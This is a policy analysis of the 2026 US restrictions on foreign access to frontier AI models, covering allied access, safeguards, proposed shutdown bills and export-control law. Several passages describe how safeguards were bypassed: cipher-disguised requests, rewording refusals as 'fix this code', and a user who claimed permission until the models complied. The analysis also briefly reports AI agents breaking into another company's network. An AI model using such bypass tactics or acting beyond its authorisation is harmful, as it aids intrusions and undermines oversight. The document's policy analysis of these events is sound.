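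Supporters of the limit can argue that the US government has ways of dealing with a hospital in Texas that it lacks with one in Toronto, even though a careful Toronto hospital may be a safer user than a careless Texas one. Officials have not made this argument explicitly, but the powers they use suggest it.

American agencies can vet an American operator's staff, inspect its security and sometimes order repairs. The executive order told CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, but no American agency can issue such directives to a foreign ministry. The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Police can arrest suspects in the United States, but they need another government's help to arrest suspects abroad, and Russia and China are unlikely to give it.

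A government's control over a company also depends on where the company is based. Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" because it is an American company. A foreign partner may have to obey its own government first, and that government could demand details of the flaws the partner has found.

Lutnick's letter was about hostile countries, but the June order also covered friendly ones, probably because of the risk of diversion, in which a permitted buyer, such as a front company in a third country, passes what it bought to a forbidden one. A worldwide licence requirement let officials ask about each foreign user before access began. However, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for imposing one on these grounds.

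Officials soon stopped basing access on users' nationality. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of the approved partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model, even though a bank in India could not. Restricting access by organisation fits the case for protecting home infrastructure better than restricting it by nationality, because organisations are mainly what the government can inspect and punish.

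### Why even close allies wait

The September request delayed a government institute in Britain, one of America's closest allies. Officials dropped the request in October, according to a report relayed by The Straits Times. The official who explained it gave a reason that began "Because they're American companies", according to Stan, and did not accuse the British of carelessness. On this view, the United States has first claim on what its companies make, however much it trusts its allies.

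Supporters can also present the delay as a question of who gets access first. Cairncross said in September that "we all face the same threat picture" and called close cooperation vital. Someone who agrees can still want American agencies to examine a model first, provided that allies receive it soon afterwards and benefit from the repairs in the meantime.

Foreign testing also creates a security risk. A foreign tester that breaks a model's safeguards has to record how it did so, on computers that American officials do not control. The Foundation for American Innovation raised this kind of risk about American agencies, but it applies at least as much to foreign ones. An exception would also be hard to limit to one ally, since others could ask for the same treatment.

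Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) suggests a different motive for limits, which is leverage over allies. It describes frontier models and chips as new instruments of American influence, under a president who no longer treats shared values as a guarantee of access. If officials want that leverage, they have a reason to keep a limit after the repairs are finished. That motive is not part of the argument for a temporary limit, even if some officials have both.

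### Why officials prefer letters and requests to public rules

Speed is the most obvious reason. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. In June, officials saw little time for consultation because Fable 5 was already public and they believed outsiders had found a way to access its full hacking abilities.

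Officials can also withdraw a letter quickly. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls altogether. A general rule would probably have taken longer to repeal, and it could have covered models that raised no concerns.

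A detailed public rule could also give attackers useful hints, just as publishing the classified hacking tests could. Gold Eagle has a similar problem. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the program's administrators were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaking them.

Many in the administration also distrust regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, got the executive order to rule out a licensing scheme because he feared "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In October Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China and secure critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National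 cyber director*).

Officials can use a request to influence a release without claiming a general power to approve models. In July a White House official objected to reports that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, on the grounds that the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Officials have kept the option of forcing companies to comply. Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path. A senior official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*. A source close to the company disputed this, saying officials gave no details in their first call and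 asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

### What would have to be true

Most of the argument rests on claims that evidence could support or refute.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| New models find dangerous flaws faster than people can fix them | The models find serious flaws in software that infrastructure relies on, and unrepaired flaws pile up even when defenders use the models too |
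| A head start makes home systems safer | Defenders at home install more important repairs before attackers can use the flaws than they would if everyone got the model at once, and the repairs reach small operators |
| Adversaries cannot get the same ability elsewhere | Rival and open-weight models stay behind for longer than the limit lasts, and few attackers steal or borrow access |
| Each added user raises the risk | The expected harm from one more user's leaks or misuse exceeds the value of the flaws that user would help to fix |
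| Nationality and place are good guides to risk | Officials can vet and deter users at home much better than users abroad, and developers can tell the two apart |
| A temporary limit is cheap | Officials can recognise when defenders have done enough, they lift the limit then, and customers and allies do not leave in the meantime |

The claim that a government's first duty is to protect its own infrastructure is a moral judgement that no measurement can settle. People who accept it can still disagree about how much risk to foreigners is acceptable for a given gain in safety at home.

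## The case for including allies and the case for no limits by nationality

Many critics of the 2026 limits agree that a government should protect its own infrastructure first, but doubt that shutting out foreigners is a good way to do it. Some want to keep a head start for defenders and extend it to allies. Others want developers to ignore nationality and rely on safeguards in the model. Both groups attacked the June order.

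### Allies inside the head start

In early June 2026, allies briefly had most of what supporters of including them want. Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea all said they had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and Britain had been in Project Glasswing from the start. Anthropic had also agreed to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU had negotiated for weeks for access and lost it within days.

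The main argument for going back to that arrangement is that American and allied systems are too closely connected to protect separately. At the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told other leaders that "we use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected" (The National, 2026).

American systems are connected to systems in allied countries, so a head start that excludes allies leaves open a way into the systems it is supposed to protect. American banks settle payments with banks in Frankfurt and Tokyo, undersea cables come ashore in two countries, and an American power company may buy its control software from a German manufacturer. An attacker who breaks into that manufacturer can hide malicious code in its next update, which the power company will install because it trusts the sender. The power company could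 then lose control of its equipment even if it had fixed every flaw in its own code.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued that withholding the models from allies was itself dangerous, because governments need them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. While a French hospital waits for access, attackers may find security flaws in its systems by other means. An American risk estimate that counts only American hospitals leaves out that harm.

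Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban had direct implications for defence, since drones and counter-drone systems now use the most capable models. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported his remarks and a warning from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about "model risk" where critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. His comparison supports having several suppliers at least as much as it supports better access to one.

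Allies also have bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund analysis points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea hold crucial parts of the chip supply chain, and concludes that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without them. If the United States wants Japan and the Netherlands to help keep chipmaking equipment from China, it has a reason not to deny them access to the models trained on the resulting chips. The analysis proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they lead to bans. It describes the existing international export control groups as too slow, because they decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists.

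*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent testers and for companies defending their own systems. The case for including allies seems strongest for testers. A testing institute needs only a small team and a few weeks, and it reports its findings to the developer, so American users benefit too. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

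Supporters also argue that foreign testers catch faults that American ones miss. This is plausible because teams with different habits try different attacks. In the best-known example, British and American government testers together broke several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, partly by disguising requests in ciphers, and Anthropic changed the design as a result, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Because the testers worked together, it's unclear whether the Americans would have found the same faults alone.

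Chatham House argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a worldwide crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. Officials in several countries would then need to trust the same evidence about what a model can do, which is harder if only one government has tested the model.

Five Democratic members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration in August to ask how it would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who pose no security threat. They warned that allies might otherwise doubt whether American systems would be available when needed.

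### Which allies, and on what terms

The administration initially refused Britain an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated they would more likely lift the limit for everyone than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. At the G7, a White House official spoke of "an open line of communication with our allies", as Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* reported. Such communication would let allies learn what the Americans had found without using the model themselves.

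Home-first advocates can add that allies receive the software fixes anyway, and that fewer people have access to the model. This is a good argument for software that both countries run. But nobody in the United States is likely to look for flaws in the code that controls Dutch flood barriers or manages a national health service's patient records. Without access to the model, the ally has to search those systems on its own or with weaker models.

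Supporters of allied access have more trouble saying who counts as an ally. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders at Evian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme and that Macron expected progress within weeks. The partners could have been countries or companies. A list of countries would admit careless organisations along with careful ones, while a list of companies would need someone to vet each one, as Anthropic already did for Glasswing.

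Any ranking of allies will also disappoint some of them. The New Statesman (2026) described a forecast in which a country's access depends on its alliance with the United States. Britain reaches the top group through Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and every EU country are outside Five Eyes, though American companies may depend on them just as much. RUSI asks who sets such tiers, by what published criteria, and how those placed in the lower tiers can appeal.

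The August framework does little to help allies with these questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework's unpublished text prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. American companies knew little more than allies did about who could become a trusted partner, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

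### Safeguards instead of borders

People who reject limits by nationality argue that harm depends on what a user asks a model to do, which safeguards can respond to and a passport check can't detect. Because the check only establishes who the user is, it lets in a criminal in Ohio and shuts out a Portuguese engineer repairing hospital software.

OpenAI explained its safeguards when it announced the limited release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes several layers:

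- OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones.
- Classifiers check each answer while the model is writing it. If they detect a possible violation in a riskier case, they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold it.
- Flagged activity can trigger a review of the account's other conversations, since a series of requests may show an intention that no single request reveals.
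- Vetted defenders can get fuller access than the public.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, mainly to find universal jailbreaks. These are methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners around the world. Sam Altman had told his staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

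OpenAI objected mostly to who chose the first users and how few there were. The company itself chose a phased release, partly because tests cannot capture every way that people might misuse a model, and it called the limited preview the best route to wider access within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the number to around 20.

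Anthropic's objections of 12 June were about evidence and standards. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that works only in particular circumstances. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few simple ones that were already known. Anthropic replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders ask models to do this every day. No tester had found a universal jailbreak.

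Anthropic then argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every company's safeguards have such gaps. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks by monitoring. It kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring, which some customers disliked. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out how.

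The security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper behind the order and concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". According to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added flaws of their own and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". A safeguard that blocked that request would also block ordinary repair work, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, as the German Marshall Fund analysis notes.

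Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Defenders obey the law and lose the tool, while attackers switch to another. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) lists people from Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom among the signatories, who eventually numbered more than 100. They also called Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over rivals such as China's freely available Kimi 2.7. That seems fair for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked much of its hacking ability, but not for Mythos 5, because Mythos Preview had been far ahead at writing exploits.

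Even a large lead may not last. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. American officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. In June, according to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies expected such hacking skills to become widely available within a year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them.

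Another argument is commercial. The five senators expected that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access would avoid building American models into important work and would hedge with Chinese ones. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the American approval system "almost vibes-based". RUSI points out that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it.

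Some of Trump's allies share the worry. David Sacks, who had helped keep a licensing scheme out of the June executive order, wrote that the way to win the AI race was to be "pro-innovation" and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

### Where safeguards fall short

According to CEPA, the White House called the June order "a last resort" and said it had acted on a warning from "a highly credible trusted partner". This defends the decision to intervene, but it doesn't explain why the order should treat foreigners differently from Americans.

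A better reply is that safeguards fail. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a young man in Addis Ababa, not an especially skilled hacker, used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the request and insisted he had permission, and the model complied.

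Those were older models, and the newer safeguards are probably harder to fool. But the difficulty Uren identifies remains. Authorised security testing and criminal hacking can look identical in a conversation, so the developer has to know who the user is and what they intend. This gives home-first advocates a fair reason to vet users before giving them a dangerous model. It is a much weaker reason to exclude people by nationality, because nationality is a poor guide to any one person's intentions.

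Safeguards can also block legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests, according to the senators. Stricter classifiers would have made its work harder. To help such a company, a developer has to give it a version with fewer safeguards, so the developer must still decide whom to trust.

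Home-first advocates can accept the critics' figures on rivals. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, defenders have that long to prepare, and in June an official thought a few weeks might be enough. Advocates can also argue that few customers would rebuild their systems around a Chinese model because of a short delay. That argument would be stronger if the government had announced when its limits would end, because in June a bank in Singapore couldn't know whether it would wait 19 days or a year.

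### Whether anyone should have a model early

Supporters of allied access want someone to control early access, but they mainly object to excluding allies. They think access in the weeks before a general release is valuable and that governments should share it with their allies. The German Marshall Fund analysis proposes that a coalition of like-minded countries agree on common standards for access and coordinate their controls.

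Opponents of nationality limits disagree about early access. Anthropic and OpenAI accept it for vetted defenders, and Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how many people depended on their software. Members of the US House of Representatives (2026) asked Cairncross in May to expand "controlled defensive access" for trusted defenders, which is compatible with Anthropic's criterion. Uren sees much less point in control of any kind. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

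These positions come apart when applied to particular users. The table shows who would probably have a new model during the first weeks:

| User | Americans first | Allies included | Chosen by role | Released to all, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American power company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI | After an American review | Yes | Yes, as a tester | Yes |
| Hospital in Toronto | No | Possibly | Probably not | Yes |
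| Brazilian volunteer who maintains a library used worldwide | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal with a false name | Only by getting past vetting | Only by getting past vetting | Only by getting past vetting | Yes, unless the safeguards stop them |

The Brazilian volunteer is a difficult case for supporters of an allied list. Their main argument is that a flaw abroad can reach American systems. A flaw in a library used worldwide reaches more of those systems than a flaw in a Toronto hospital does. If supporters give the volunteer access, they are choosing people by what they maintain, and alliance no longer matters much. Chatham House also expects a scheme for certain countries to increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without. Brazil and Indonesia would then be in the position France was in in June, with the same reason to look at Chinese models.

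The last row weakens the case for immediate general release. A criminal who gets past the safeguards on the first day can start looking for flaws while the Toronto hospital is still waiting for its supplier to write a patch. If defenders can repair a great deal during a few weeks of exclusive access, immediate release takes a serious advantage away from them, and it makes sense to argue about who belongs on the list. If most repairs take many months, as the backlog among open-source maintainers suggests they might, a place on the list is much less useful to Americans and allies alike.

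## The case for a power set by statute, and what present law allows

Many people who disagree about which foreigners should have early access to a model still want Congress to let officials restrict a dangerous model for a limited time, under a public law. The law would state what triggers the power, how long an order lasts, what reasons officials must give, how a court can review the order and what ends it. The public knew none of these things about the June order when it took effect.

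### Who wants a statute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a law in an essay days before the government used export controls against his company. The law professor Rozenshtein quotes the essay in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, but he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic has a stake in such a statute, because it would also bind competitors and set a procedure the company could plan for.

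The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The left-leaning think tank objects to one president having sole and secret control over releases. It points out that officials with an unpublished list of trusted partners could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and keep it from the Democratic National Committee. It wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use to impose it.

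In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant De Mooy (2026) also accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. Her most demanding proposal would let a developer release its model when the time for review runs out, unless officials named a legal power and stated their grounds for using it. Delay would then favour release, whereas it now favours the government because a developer that cooperates waits until officials are satisfied.

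A clear power would also be easier to use. Officials who now hesitate because export law fits AI models badly would have a firm legal basis for shutting one down. As a result, foreign customers might face more interruptions, though shorter and better explained ones.

### The bills compared

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create a shutdown power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the secretary of commerce. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA. The table compares both bills with the June order.

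| | June order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials' judgement that hostile military intelligence services might get the models | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model escaping control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage |
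| Clock | None | At most 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 5 days for an answer; no limit on the order itself |
| Reasons | Few, in a private letter | A preliminary basis at once; written facts and reasons for a final order, published with any redactions | A report to Congress |
| Court review | Very limited | Federal district court in Washington, mostly for final orders | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
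| End | When officials chose, after 18 days | When the order lapses, its stated conditions are met or the risk has passed | None stated |

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to what its supporters ask for, but it might have changed less in June than they hope. The order lasted 18 days, so it could have remained provisional throughout, and Commerce would not have had to publish it. No court could have reviewed it before a final order, except on a claim that the act itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic would still have gained a statement of the conditions for lifting the order and a hearing within weeks at which, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary must justify the order. The bill gives customers no right to that hearing.

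Officials would also have had to meet the bill's threshold for an order. Even the preliminary determination needed for a provisional order must concern a disaster on the scale the bill describes. Anthropic would have replied, as it did in June, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The bill does not make clear how much that would matter. It covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", but its exception for public information excludes information that is otherwise available only from another AI model.

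An order under the bill could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", which seems broad enough to allow a limit by nationality. Such an order might not cover foreign testers, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it. A developer could therefore keep giving models to UK AISI for evaluation under an order that restricted only deployment.

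The secretary can renew a final order every 90 days without limit, but each renewal requires a new finding. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. De Mooy warns that more efficient training makes such thresholds less effective. The bill would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with fewer operations, and Commerce would presumably go back to export letters.

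The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different problem, models that go rogue. Its sponsors introduced it after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network, and Rep. Ted Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut such models down, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A report that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards would not have triggered the act, because no incident had occurred. If the secretary does not answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails, which is the opposite of De Mooy's default.

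*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, criticises the gap between what officials would learn under the act and what they could do about it. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed no one, but the secretary could act only against very large risks. This is a real drawback of a strict trigger. A looser trigger would make it easier for officials to catch a danger early, but also to punish a company they disliked.

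Obernolte and Trahan had earlier published a wider discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would also stop states from regulating model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. De Mooy's description of the draft mentions transparency, audits and security testing, but no power to suspend a model. The Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of the draft.

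None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the act as pending in committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed.

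### What the June letter relied on

For now, officials who want to restrict a model have to use laws written for other purposes. The main one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations.

The legal form of Lutnick's letter was unclear until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received one last year. Lutnick's letter was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world.

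Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and both fit the order badly. The regulation, section 744.22, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence gives some support to a finding of such a risk. It is harder to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer on that basis. The government's best answer is that the item could be diverted to those services, but that reasoning would extend a rule about a few countries to every country.

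The other ground was section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This ground helps the government more, because the section expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence. But the section covers only technologies that an interagency process has identified, and according to S&P Global, the letter had not gone through interagency review. Commerce could point out that it listed AI as a candidate technology in 2018, although listing a candidate falls short of identifying it.

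It is also uncertain whether a model counts as "technology". The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind. A Biden-era rule would have controlled the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

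### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5, running in an American data centre, to check some code. The model's weights stay in the United States, so the government has to show that something controlled has left the country, or that Anthropic has released controlled technology or source code to a foreigner.

Commerce's guidance makes that hard. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. The engineer in Lyon learns nothing about how Fable 5 works from seeing its corrections to her code. The same reasoning covers a French student who uses the model in Boston.

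The government could argue that distillation turns access into a slow release of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing model answers to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because Commerce chose to exempt object code and has made no such choice about model answers.

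Rozenshtein suggests that the government could make a better argument by treating the answers themselves as the exports. If the model writes a working exploit for someone in Moscow, the exploit may well be information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool, and Anthropic has certainly sent it abroad. This argument could justify a rule against giving foreigners particular kinds of answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that the safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from reaching foreign users, a claim Anthropic disputed. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention their answers.

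In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let Commerce control remote access to items. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the department did not then regard cloud services as exports. The sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Office of Rep. Michael Lawler's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions that Commerce lacked the power, though critics of the June order treat it as proof. One chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle the meaning of an act that Congress passed in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

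The bill would settle much of the dispute if it became law. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, according to the congressional summary on Congress Docket. Under this definition, even the student in Boston would count if the data centre were in Virginia. Commerce would have to find that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. Supporters were mostly thinking of Chinese companies renting American AI chips. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and was still awaiting passage in late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

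The critics probably have the better reading of present law on ordinary use of a hosted model. The government has a strong case where foreign employees of Anthropic handle the weights, and a reasonable one where the model's answers contain working exploits.

### The emergency economic powers act

A president might also be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most American sanctions. Once a president declares an emergency, the Treasury can forbid whole classes of transactions with foreigners. It has already used the act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the question of what counts as an export would matter much less.

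The act has its own obstacle, an exemption for "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 Trump used the act to restrict the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, but federal courts blocked both sets of restrictions. The TikTok rulings relied on the exemption, because people use the app to share videos and other information, while the WeChat ruling relied on free speech.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the exemption does not limit export regulations. But section 1754(b) of the Export Control Reform Act appears to extend it to them, by barring Commerce from controlling items that the emergency powers act exempts. If so, the exemption could also apply to the June order. A model's answers may not qualify, however, because the Treasury reads the exemption as protecting works that already exist, and a model writes each answer on request.

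### The Legion suit and the limits on court review

Only one lawsuit is known to have challenged the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

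Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls, so no court ruled on the legal questions. One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic, which had the most at stake and knew the most about the evidence, chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests this may have been the quicker way to get the models back.

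Legion would have struggled to win in court. Americans usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that review. A challenger can claim only that the government has violated the Constitution or that officials have plainly acted outside their powers.

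*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard the second claim is to win. Commerce had blacklisted a textile company from Xinjiang, and the company argued that the 2018 act did not permit this. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It held that an ordinary legal mistake was not enough and that the company had to show officials had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Legion's reading of "export" may well be correct, but a court could find it the better reading and still rule for the government.

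Export cases also tend to end before a judgment. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over arms export licences as moot because officials had agreed to resume processing the applications. The TikTok and WeChat suits ended the same way in 2021, according to Thompson Hine, after a new administration changed course. When the company Defense Distributed challenged limits on publishing files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot because the arms rules the company had sued over no longer covered the files (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

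Courts make an exception to mootness for a wrong that is too brief to litigate and likely to happen again to the same person. An 18-day order is brief, but Legion would also have had to show that it could reasonably expect another one.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

The limits on judicial review do not apply to constitutional claims, so free speech may be a future challenger's strongest ground. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

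Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts accept prior restraints only with safeguards, but the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for prompt review by a judge.

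The ruling has little formal authority because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it within months to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

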